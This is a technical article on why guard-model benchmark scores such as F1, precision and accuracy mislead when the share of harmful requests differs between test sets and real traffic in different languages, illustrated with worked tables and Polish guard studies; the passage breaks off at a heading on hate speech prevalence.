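# Why guard model accuracy on benchmarks misleads when the prevalence of harmful content varies by language

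## Guard models, their benchmarks and the measures used to judge them

A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside the AI chat model it protects and labels the text entering or leaving the system as safe or harmful. Developers compare guard models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known labels. In many benchmarks, a third to two thirds of the items are harmful. In real use, harmful requests are usually rare, and their share of all requests, called the prevalence, can differ by language. Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar mismatch between the patients in a study of a test and the people who later take it, and their methods apply to guard models with little change.

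### What a guard model does

An input guard reads the user's request before the chat model receives it, and an output guard reads the answer before the user does. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, gives reasons for having both. Stopping a request early avoids running the chat model, while the output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. The output check may slow the product down, since the system may have to hold the answer back until the guard has read it. Some products screen only requests or only answers, and some guards judge both in a single call.

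When a guard judges a prompt and response together, the prompt can bias its judgment of the response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, pairs safe and harmful prompts with safe and harmful responses. The best-performing guard on the benchmark was more likely to call a response harmful after a harmful prompt, regardless of what the response contained. It was also notably weak on harmful responses to safe prompts, which are the cases that justify having an output guard.

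The simplest output is a label. The guard in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Other guards also return a number. The multilingual input guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence score. The operator's software can then let the request pass, block it, log it, send it to a larger model or a human reviewer, or return a fixed safe reply, such as a refusal with a helpline number. A false alarm deprives a user of an answer if the software blocks every flagged request, but takes up a reviewer's time if the software sends flagged requests to review.

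### Four counts and eight measures

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 requests. According to the reference labels, the judgements (usually by people) that testers treat as the truth, 400 are harmful and 600 harmless. A guard reads them all, with this result:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 360 | 30 | 390 |
| Guard lets through | 40 | 570 | 610 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

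These error rates are realistic for a good guard in 2026. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model misses 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and flags 4.3 percent of harmless ones, on average over seven benchmarks. All the usual measures come from the four inner cells of the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value | Items it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of harmful requests that the guard flags | 360 / 400 | 90% | Harmful only |
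| Specificity | Share of harmless requests that the guard lets through | 570 / 600 | 95% | Harmless only |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the guard flags | 30 / 600 | 5% | Harmless only |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged requests that are truly harmful | 360 / 390 | 92.3% | Both |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged requests that are truly harmless | 570 / 610 | 93.4% | Both |
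| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 930 / 1,000 | 93% | Both |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 720 / 790 | 91.1% | Both |
| Alert rate | Share of all requests that the guard flags | 390 / 1,000 | 39% | Both |

Sensitivity is calculated from the harmful column alone, and specificity and the false positive rate from the harmless column alone. The other five measures combine the columns, so they depend on how many items of each kind the tester included. If the tester adds 600 more harmless requests of the same sort, the guard will flag about 30 of them. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, but precision falls from 92.3 to 85.7 percent, F1 from 91.1 to 87.8 percent, and the alert rate from 39 to 26 percent, even though the guard itself is the same.

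F1 is usually the main score reported for guard models. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same figure plus all the errors, which here gives 720 / (720 + 30 + 40). F1 ignores the 570 harmless requests that the guard rightly let through. Accuracy counts them, so a guard that flagged nothing would still be 60 percent accurate on this test set, and more accurate on a set with fewer harmful items. Because F1 does not distinguish missed harmful requests from wrongly flagged harmless ones, Artificial Analysis plots sensitivity against specificity alongside its F1 ranking.

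### Thresholds and the ROC curve

When a guard produces a score, the operator chooses a threshold above which the guard flags a request. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Sensitivity is calculated only from harmful items and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so the curve stays the same if a tester adds more harmless items of the same sort.

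An operator has to choose one point on the curve by setting a threshold. The best classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has an area under the curve of 0.990. At a threshold of 0.25, which the developers selected on validation data, it has a sensitivity of 95.9 percent and a precision of 95.2 percent. A different threshold would change the sensitivity and precision but not the area.

Rules for choosing a guard's threshold depend on assumptions about the traffic. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and evaluates its guards on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. On an evenly split set, that threshold also gives the highest accuracy. Using it therefore amounts to treating harmful and harmless requests as equally common and the two kinds of error as equally bad. The paper also sets a "pessimistic" threshold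 at the lowest score of any known harmful item, which catches every harmful item in that dataset, however many false alarms result. *HaloGuard 1.0* calibrates a separate threshold for each label, favouring sensitivity for high-risk categories and fewer false alarms for categories where most requests are legitimate.

### How a multilingual benchmark comes about

PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, began as an English test set called WildGuardTest. To build WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues took 1,725 pairs of synthetic prompts and responses. Some prompts were direct requests and others were adversarial, worded to evade safety measures. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority vote became the reference label. The researchers discarded judgements on which no two annotators agreed. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the set and manually inspected the items where its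 labels differed from the annotators' labels.

For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, translate this set, critique the likely errors in each translation, and then revise it. Each translation kept the label of its English original. Including English, the resulting set covers 17 languages with 1,725 items each, or about 29,000 in all. To check translations and labels, the researchers drew 50 items per language from their training and test data, and three annotators judged each item in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement) and a low of 0.76 for Japanese. The annotators agreed much less with one another, at 0.46.

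Translated prompts keep their original labels, so every language has the same share of harmful prompts. In WildGuardTest, 754 of the 1,699 prompts with a usable harmfulness label are harmful (44 percent). The share is the same in Thai, Swedish and Arabic.

PolyGuardPrompts uses the same items, and so the same share of harmful prompts, in every language, which helps when comparing a guard's skill across languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's guard Granite Guardian 3.1 had an F1 of 84.2 in English and 60.6 in Thai on this benchmark. Because the items match, the gap must come from the guard's error rates or from faults in the translation. But in real use, the share of harmful requests varies by language. A guard with the same sensitivity and specificity in two languages will have different precision if their harmful shares differ, and comparing PolyGuardPrompts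 scores cannot reveal this. The benchmark's size is also less impressive than it looks, because its 29,000 items are translations of one small pool, with the same 754 harmful prompts in each language.

Other builders have tried to make their benchmarks less dependent on English. Joshi and colleagues built a benchmark in nine languages by adapting names, customs and places in the English text to the target culture, then running it through Google Translate. They dropped items whose safety label changed when they translated the text back. *PL-Guard* (2025) presents a manually annotated Polish benchmark and notes how heavily PolyGuard relies on machine translation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, avoided translation. They extracted safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings, had language models write queries directly in each language, and paired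 each unsafe starting query with a minimally reworded safe version. Such a benchmark can contain requests that would not appear in an English pool. But its builders still choose the share of harmful content, and the pairing means that share starts near one half in every language.

### The harmful share of current benchmarks

Guard model developers still use a few English test sets from 2024 and earlier, which vary widely in composition. The counts below for WildGuardTest, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and SimpleSafetyTests come from Rao and colleagues, and those for XSTest and ToxicChat come from Artificial Analysis.

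| Benchmark | Prompts | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Aegis Safety Test | 359 | 233 | 65% |
| WildGuardTest (and PolyGuardPrompts in each language) | 1,699 | 754 | 44% |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 | 44% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 522 | 31% |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | about 360 | about 7% |

*WildGuard* also gives a second count for WildGuardTest, 810 harmful prompts out of 1,756, or 46 percent, but the difference matters little here. ToxicChat has the lowest share because it consists of real prompts that users typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. Its share rises to 13 percent, or 362 of 2,853, if one counts only the prompts that people had annotated, as Rao and colleagues did.

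XSTest has the same harmful share as WildGuardTest but is designed to test for false alarms. Its 250 safe prompts are hard negatives, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones because they contain words common in unsafe requests.

SimpleSafetyTests has no harmless items, and neither do the 239 prompts that guard developers take from another benchmark, HarmBench. A guard cannot raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is 100 percent if it flags anything, and it would earn a perfect F1 by flagging every request. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes both sets in its seven-benchmark average. Meta's Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9 across all seven benchmarks and would average 67.2 without these two.

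The harmful share can also differ between the prompts and responses of one benchmark. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 285 harmful responses among the 1,725 in WildGuardTest, or 17 percent, against 44 percent for the prompts. The guard in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, would score an F1 of about 92 on the prompts and 84 on the responses. The best guard that Kumar and colleagues trained scores 87 on the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts and 74 on the responses. Responses may well be harder to judge, but part of that gap comes from the smaller share of harmful content among them.

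### Why builders add harmful items

Builders enrich their test sets with harmful prompts because a random sample of traffic would contain too few to measure sensitivity. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 1,725 would contain about two harmful requests, and sensitivity measured on two requests can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. With 754 harmful prompts, a measured sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points. To find 754 harmful requests by random sampling, annotators would have to read about 754,000 requests, and three annotators would have to read each one if each needs three opinions.

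Training sets have the same problem. For the part of their training data that comes from real conversations, Rao and colleagues sampled 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts from two large public collections, using labels from OpenAI's moderation service. This even split results from the sampling and does not reflect how common harmful prompts are in real conversations.

Medical researchers call this approach a case-control design. To study a test for a rare disease, they give it to a group of patients already diagnosed with the disease and a group of people without it. They estimate sensitivity from the patients and specificity from the healthy controls. Testing everyone who comes to a clinic instead requires far more people to reach the same number of patients, but it preserves the natural proportion of sick to healthy.

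A doctor cannot tell from a case-control study how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill, because the researchers fixed the ratio of patients to controls. The doctor also needs to know the prevalence of the disease among the people who take the test, and has to get it from another source. An operator who reads a guard benchmark has the same problem. The sensitivity and specificity can serve as estimates for live traffic, as long as the harmful and harmless requests there resemble those in the test. But precision, F1 and alert rate also depend on the share of requests that are harmful, which is 44% in WildGuardTest, about six times the share that Artificial Analysis gives for the real prompts in ToxicChat.

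## How the share of harmful requests changes what a flag means

An operator who sees a flag wants to know how likely the flagged request is to be harmful, which is the guard's precision. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, reminded doctors that sensitivity and specificity alone do not give this probability. To calculate it, the operator also needs the prevalence, which here is the share of requests that are harmful.

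### From error rates to precision

Let π stand for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Harmful requests make up a share π of the traffic, and the guard flags a share Se of them, so true flags are π × Se of all requests. Harmless requests make up 1 − π, and the guard wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those, so false flags are (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) of all requests. Precision is true flags divided by all flags:

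precision = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

This is Bayes' theorem, which here turns the probability that a harmful request is flagged into the probability that a flagged request is harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, π was 0.4, Se 0.90 and Sp 0.95. The formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03), or 92.3 percent, the same share as in the table.

The relation is simpler in odds, which compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. A prevalence of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing true flags by false flags gives:

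odds that a flagged request is harmful = π / (1 − π) × Se / (1 − Sp)

The factor π / (1 − π) is the prior odds that a request is harmful, before the guard has read it. The factor Se / (1 − Sp) is the positive likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the guard is to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. For this guard, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the odds after a flag are 18 to 99, or 2 true flags for every 11 false ones, so precision is 2 / 13, or 15.4 percent. Medical statisticians like the likelihood ratio because it does not change with prevalence. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* gives the conversion in this form so that a doctor can apply one published ratio to any group of patients whose prevalence is known.

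All these calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* explains that, in medicine, this assumes only the patient's disease status affects the test result. For a guard, it assumes that all harmful requests are equally likely to be flagged, whatever their language, topic or wording, and that the same holds among harmless requests. Real traffic does not meet this assumption, but holding error rates fixed isolates the effect of prevalence, which is already large.

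### One guard at four levels of prevalence

The next table shows how the same guard, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, classifies 100,000 requests at each of four prevalences.

| Prevalence | Harmful requests | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 94.7% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 500 | 48.6% |
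| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 100 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |

When 50 percent of requests are harmful, about one flag in 19 is wrong. When 0.1 percent are harmful, there are about 55 false flags for every true one. The number of false flags hardly changes between 5 percent and 0.1 percent, because nearly all requests are harmless in both cases, so precision falls sharply because there are fewer harmful requests to find.

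Suppose an operator runs this guard in two languages with identical error rates, and 5 percent of requests are harmful in one language and 0.1 percent in the other. About half the flags in the first language will be wrong, compared with 98 percent in the second. If the operator suspends accounts after a single flag, the same shares of suspensions will be unjustified.

Precision reaches 50 percent when the prior odds that a request is harmful equal one divided by the likelihood ratio. For a ratio of 18, this happens at a prevalence of 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent, and most flags are wrong at any lower prevalence. The smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model has a ratio of about 21, based on its average error rates over seven benchmarks, so most of its flags would be wrong wherever fewer than about 4.5 percent of requests are harmful.

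The negative predictive value, by contrast, rises as prevalence falls. At a prevalence of 50 percent, 90.5 percent of the requests that this guard lets through are harmless. At 0.1 percent, the figure is 99.99 percent, but 99.9 percent of requests were already harmless before filtering.

When harmful requests are rare, reducing false alarms raises a guard's precision much more than reducing misses. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a guard with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false positive rate has a precision of 15.4 percent. Raising its sensitivity to 100 percent lifts precision only to 16.8 percent, while halving its false positive rate instead lifts precision to 26.7 percent. For half its flags to be correct at 90 percent sensitivity, the guard would need a false positive rate of about 0.9 percent.

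*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar example for systems that intervene in fraudulent video and voice calls. Its hypothetical defence stops 90 percent of attacks and lets 99 percent of legitimate calls through undisturbed. The defence's precision is 47.6 percent if one call in a hundred is an attack, 8.3 percent if one in a thousand is, and 0.9 percent if one in ten thousand is. The area under the ROC curve is the same in all three cases. If the defence instead let 99.9 percent of legitimate calls through, its precision would be 47.4 percent at one attack in a thousand, so cutting false alarms tenfold almost exactly offsets a tenfold fall in prevalence. Ho and colleagues want developers to report precision at stated base rates across a plausible range, since an operator rarely knows the true rate.

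In medicine, serious illness is much more common among hospital patients than in general practice, because general practitioners have already chosen whom to refer. *Papers that report diagnostic or screening tests* explains that general practitioners therefore distrust tests developed only on hospital patients, and that a good diagnostic test is not necessarily a good screening test. An input guard on a public chatbot is a screening test, because it checks every message users send.

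The same arithmetic applies to medical AI. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives the example of an AI that reads heart traces. It detects 79 percent of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and wrongly flags 20.5 percent of people without it. Among 1,000 people in a study population where 8.4 percent had the condition, the AI would correctly flag about 66 and wrongly flag about 188. That is a precision of 26 percent, even though the condition was more common in the study population than usual.

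### How F1 and accuracy can change the order of two guards

Precision at a single prevalence is little help in choosing which guard to buy, so an operator has to compare guards, usually by F1. The table below compares the guard from the previous table, here called the sensitive guard, with a selective guard that catches only 70 percent of harmful requests but lets 99.5 percent of harmless ones through. The last column is for a program that never flags anything.

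| Prevalence | Precision: sensitive / selective | F1: sensitive / selective | Accuracy: sensitive / selective | Accuracy: flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% / 99.3% | 0.92 / 0.82 | 92.5% / 84.8% | 50% |
| 5% | 48.6% / 88.1% | 0.63 / 0.78 | 94.8% / 98.0% | 95% |
| 1% | 15.4% / 58.6% | 0.26 / 0.64 | 95.0% / 99.2% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% / 12.3% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 95.0% / 99.5% | 99.9% |

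The sensitive guard has a much higher F1 than the selective guard at a prevalence of 50 percent, but a much lower one at 1 percent. F1 gives a missed harmful request and a false alarm the same weight, but the number of each depends on prevalence. In 100,000 requests at 50 percent, the sensitive guard makes 5,000 misses and 2,500 false alarms, and the selective guard makes 15,000 misses and 250 false alarms. The sensitive guard scores higher because most of the errors are misses. At 1 percent, most of the errors are false alarms, with 4,950 from the sensitive guard and 495 from the selective guard, compared with 100 and 300 misses.

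The point at which two guards tie can be worked out from their error rates. If guard A is the more sensitive and f is each guard's false positive rate, the F1 scores are equal when:

π / (1 − π) = (Se_B × f_A − Se_A × f_B) / (Se_A − Se_B)

For these two guards the right-hand side is 0.1525, which corresponds to a prevalence of 13.2 percent. WildGuardTest is above that prevalence, with 44 percent of its prompts harmful, and ToxicChat is below it, with about 7 percent. Someone would therefore choose the sensitive guard after testing on WildGuardTest and the selective guard after testing on ToxicChat, even if each guard's error rates were the same on both sets.

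The ranking of the two guards by accuracy also reverses, but at a prevalence of 18.4 percent, below which the selective guard is more accurate. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless requests. Eisenberg, in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, notes that it always lies between the two, and exactly midway when half the patients are ill. As prevalence falls, accuracy moves towards specificity, and the harmful requests a guard misses barely affect it. At 1 percent, a program that flags nothing is 99 percent accurate, compared with 95 percent for the sensitive guard and 99.2 percent for the selective guard. Eisenberg wanted published assessments of tests to standardise accuracy and predictive values for prevalence, because patients in studies are ill more often than those in ordinary practice.

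F1 is zero for a program that flags nothing, but it is misleadingly high for one that flags everything when harmful items are common. If π is the prevalence of harmful items, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.67 on an evenly split set and 0.02 at a prevalence of 1 percent.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, calculated a baseline of this kind for their own Polish guard, which classifies text into five categories (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm). They compared it with Bielik Guard, a Polish guard with the same categories, on Gadzi Język, a set of harmful Polish prompts of which about 97 percent concern crime. Their test portion had 333 prompts, 322 of them labelled as crime, and some prompts had more than one label. A program that labels every prompt only as crime gets 322 labels right, adds 11 wrong ones and misses 53 in other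 categories. Its micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories, is 0.910. On the same prompts, Bielik Guard scored 0.903 and Baszta 0.929, after Górski and colleagues had tuned both.

The Baszta developers concluded that their guard's micro F1 is almost no evidence of competence, although its lead over Bielik Guard on that measure was statistically significant. On macro F1, the plain average of the five category scores, the crime-only program does far worse than either guard, scoring 0.197 against 0.712 for Baszta and 0.782 for Bielik Guard. But with only four vulgar prompts in the set of 520, macro F1 is too unstable to rank the two guards. Few developers publish a baseline like the crime-only program, though it takes only a minute to calculate.

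### Do rankings carry over?

A developer could reply that buyers use benchmarks to choose between guards, not to predict how well a guard will perform in use, so it doesn't matter that the scores are too high if the guards rank in the same order at every prevalence.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) make this argument in *HALLMARK* about classifiers that look for invented references in scientific papers. They compare 13 such tools on a set in which 54 percent of the references are false, but they expect about 2 percent in real submissions. At that rate, even the best independent tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have a precision of only about 16 percent. But when Kim and colleagues varied the prevalence from 1 to 5 percent, the order of the tools by precision stayed essentially fixed.

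In the odds formula, two guards that screen the same traffic have the same prior odds, so the guard with the higher likelihood ratio has higher precision at every prevalence. The selective guard's ratio is 140 and the sensitive guard's is 18, so the selective guard has higher precision in every row of the table, including the 50 percent row, where the sensitive guard has the higher F1.

Ranking tools by F1 can give a different order when prevalence changes, as two of the tools that Kim and colleagues tested show. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 detects 91.6 percent of false references and wrongly flags 16.1 percent of real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro detects 47.6 percent and wrongly flags 5.0 percent. On the benchmark, Sonnet's F1 is 0.89 and Gemini's is 0.63. If 2 percent of references were false and the error rates stayed the same, Sonnet's F1 would be 0.19 and Gemini's 0.24. Gemini has the higher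 F1 whenever prevalence is below about 6.6 percent. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing tools on detection rate and false positive rate, and on F1 only within a single test set.

The defence holds for precision as long as error rates stay the same. It also holds for F1 and accuracy when one guard beats the other on both sensitivity and specificity, because that guard makes fewer errors of each kind at any prevalence. It can fail in the cases where a buyer most needs help, when one guard catches more harmful requests and the other raises fewer false alarms.

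Ranking guards by precision is also not enough to choose one. A guard that caught 10 percent of harmful requests and flagged 0.05 percent of harmless ones would have a likelihood ratio of 200. It would have higher precision than the selective guard at any given share of harmful requests, but it would miss nine in ten of them.

The argument also applies only to guards that read the same traffic. Across languages, the prior odds differ, so they do not cancel. The sensitive guard has a precision of 48.6 percent in a language community where 5 percent of requests are harmful, and the selective guard has a precision of 12.3 percent where 0.1 percent are. An operator who compared the two figures would think the selective guard was worse, even though it has the higher likelihood ratio.

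Benchmarks can barely measure very low false positive rates. WildGuardTest has 945 harmless prompts, so the selective guard would wrongly flag about five of them. With five errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true false positive rate runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. At a prevalence of 1 percent, precision would be nearly 80 percent at the low end of that range and below 40 percent at the high end.

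### A test on 3,000 Polish prompts

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran seven guards at their default settings on real traffic in one language. They used 3,000 random prompts from conversations between Polish users and language models, with no filtering for dangerous content. A flag in any category counted. Two people then judged the flagged prompts, and a third settled disagreements.

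The paper gives rates, and the counts below follow from them.

| Guard | Flags | Truly harmful | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.65% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B v1.1 | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75.28% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67.27% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.36% |
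| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.82% |

Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 found about 66 harmful prompts in 85 flags, while Qwen3Guard, a multilingual guard from Alibaba, found about the same number in 581. Qwen3Guard therefore raised about eight false alarms for each harmful prompt it found, while Bielik Guard raised one for every three or four. HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish guard and the same size as the smaller Bielik model, found 65 in 206 flags. These gaps are far too wide to be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Bielik Guard's precision, based on 85 flags, is about 68 to 85 percent, while the interval for HerBERT-PL-Guard ends below 40 percent.

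The table is weak evidence for ranking the models, because Wróbel and colleagues were testing their own model, Bielik Guard. They had also trained it partly on prompts from Polish users of language models, which were similar to the test prompts but not the same ones.

The guards also looked for different harms. The annotators judged each guard's flags by that guard's own list of categories: five for Bielik Guard, nine for Qwen3Guard, 14 for Llama Guard and 15 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, one of which is "safe". Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each found 66 harmful prompts, but not necessarily the same ones. Wróbel and colleagues argue that the low precision of the multilingual guards is real, since most of their flags were wrong even by their own definitions of harm. That seems right, because a wider definition should count more prompts as harmful and so raise precision, other things being equal, yet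 the guards with the widest definitions did worse. Still, classifying prompts with 14 categories is harder than with five, and Wróbel and colleagues concede that the differences in precision reflect both the models and the tasks.

The paper reports "false positive rates" of 0.63 percent for Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 and 17.17 percent for Qwen3Guard, which appear to be false alarms divided by all 3,000 prompts. The usual definition divides by harmless prompts only, but the researchers did not know how many there were because they labelled only prompts that at least one guard had flagged. This makes little difference here, since Qwen3Guard's rate would rise only from 17.2 to 17.8 percent if 100 of the prompts were harmful.

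The two versions of the 0.1B model are the easiest to compare because they differ only in a corrected threshold for crime. On Gadzi Język, where every prompt is harmful, the correction lowered sensitivity from 70.2 to 55.7 percent and F1 from 0.82 to 0.71, and raised precision only from 97.7 to 98.5 percent. On the random prompts, the corrected version found eight fewer harmful prompts but raised 17 fewer false alarms, and its precision was ten points higher. Its F1 on these prompts would also be higher if fewer than 121 of the 3,000, or about 4 percent, were harmful by Bielik Guard's definition.

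### The same guards on a Polish benchmark

Górski and colleagues tested three of these guards and their own on PolyGuard-PL, the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, in which 43.7 percent of the prompts are harmful. They also recorded the share of the 520 Gadzi Język prompts that each guard flagged. The table below gives precision on PolyGuard-PL, calculated from the published F1 and false positive rates, and its last column repeats the result of Wróbel and colleagues on random prompts.

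| Guard | F1, PolyGuard-PL | False positive rate, PolyGuard-PL | Precision, PolyGuard-PL | Share of Gadzi Język flagged | Precision, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.816 | 7.0% | about 89% | 99.2% | 31.55% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.766 | 8.5% | about 86% | 98.5% | 11.36% |
| Baszta 1.0 | 0.562 | 35.7% | about 55% | 90.6% | not tested |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 0.475 | 19.7% | about 61% | 67.5% | 77.65% |

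The guards with broad lists of harms do well on PolyGuard-PL, while Bielik Guard falls from first place to last on F1. Bielik Guard and Baszta both score below the 0.61 that a program would get by flagging everything. An operator who chose by this benchmark would pick HerBERT-PL-Guard or Qwen3Guard. On the random prompts, that operator would have had to handle 206 or 581 flags, instead of 85, to find about the same number of harmful prompts.

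Górski and colleagues attribute the contrast to prevalence. Harmful prompts probably made up only a few percent of the random sample, and a guard that flags many prompts can do well on a set enriched with harmful ones but have very low precision on ordinary traffic. They conclude that the guards' ranking in one table does not carry over to the other, and that neither table justifies calling one guard better.

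The conclusion is sound, but prevalence explains only part of it. If error rates stay fixed, a change in prevalence cannot change how the guards rank by precision, yet Bielik Guard moved from behind both rivals to well ahead of them. The likelihood ratios implied by the PolyGuard-PL results are about 11 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 8 for Qwen3Guard and 2 for Bielik Guard. If 2.5 percent of the random prompts were harmful, which is the share that the older Bielik version found by itself, these ratios would give a precision of about 22 percent for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 17 percent for Qwen3Guard and 5 percent for Bielik Guard. The actual figures were 32, 11 and 78 percent. Prevalence therefore accounts for most of the fall in the two broad guards' precision from nearly 90 percent. It cannot explain Bielik Guard's result, so that guard's error rates must have been very different in the two tests.

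Several differences between the tests could have caused this. Wróbel and colleagues ran Bielik Guard at its default threshold, whereas Górski and colleagues used thresholds they had fitted on a more balanced Polish set. At the default, Bielik Guard's F1 on PolyGuard-PL was lower still, at 0.290. The benchmark's labels also follow the Llama Guard list of harms, which HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained to reproduce, partly on Polish translations of the PolyGuard and WildGuard training data. By design, Bielik Guard does not cover some categories that other guards do, such as disinformation and attempts to get round a chat model's safety rules. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Górski and colleagues counted as safe. Counting it as a flag raised Qwen3Guard's false positive rate from 7.8 to 46.8 percent on another Polish set, made up of moderated posts from a social media site.

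### The case for ranking guards by sensitivity

Some researchers would object to this focus on false alarms. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 open guards on 79,331 English prompts and ranked them by sensitivity, because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging harmless content. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest sensitivity, 84.0 percent. Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision, 82.2 percent, but missed more than half of the harmful prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard missed three-quarters of them. Harsh and colleagues call such guards dangerously conservative and say that no level of precision makes up for a sensitivity of 25 percent.

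They have a point, because a guard can get high precision by flagging only the most blatant requests, and an operator who looks only at flags won't see what it missed. At every prevalence, the selective guard in the worked example lets through three times as many harmful requests as the sensitive one. Kim and colleagues, who stress false alarms, accept that ranking by sensitivity can be reasonable, depending on the prevalence, how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other, and how much reviewers can handle.

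But a program that flags every prompt would rank first by sensitivity alone, with 100 percent. On this benchmark, where 54.7 percent of the prompts are harmful, it would also have an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 guards. The published figures imply that the top-ranked Qwen3Guard flagged about 46 percent of the harmless prompts. Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as a flag. If they had not, its sensitivity would have been 46.8 percent and it would have ranked tenth.

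Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that the harmless prompts in this set are unusual. All of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and are classed as harmless based on an automatic toxicity score. A guard would probably flag a smaller share of everyday requests than of these prompts.

Harsh and colleagues also raised the cut-off on that score above which a prompt from that collection counts as harmful, which reduced the harmful share of the whole benchmark from 90.6 to 24.4 percent. They report that the ranking is stable, which is true at the top of the sensitivity ranking but not of the F1 ranking. As the harmful share falls, Qwen3Guard drops from first to tenth in F1 and ShieldGemma rises from eleventh to third. Prevalence is not the only cause, because moving the cut-off also changes which prompts count as harmful, and the guards' sensitivity changes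 with it. Still, guards that flag less move up the F1 ranking as harmful prompts become rarer, as expected from the arithmetic.

Almost everyone would agree that missing a harmful request is worse than raising a false alarm, but an operator choosing between guards also has to know how much worse, and how many false alarms come with each additional catch. On the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, replacing ShieldGemma with Qwen3Guard adds about three false alarms for every four additional harmful prompts caught, which looks worthwhile. If the error rates stay the same but only 5 percent of requests are harmful, the switch adds about 17 false alarms for each additional catch. At 1 percent it adds 88, and at 0.1 percent nearly 900. An operator who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer Qwen3Guard in a language community where 5 percent of requests are harmful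 and ShieldGemma in one where 1 percent are.

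## How often harmful requests occur in different languages

The best measurements of prevalence by language come from social media, where people have labeled random samples of posts. Studies of chatbot traffic mostly count what a classifier flagged, so their counts include false alarms as well as harmful requests.

### Hate speech on Twitter in eight languages

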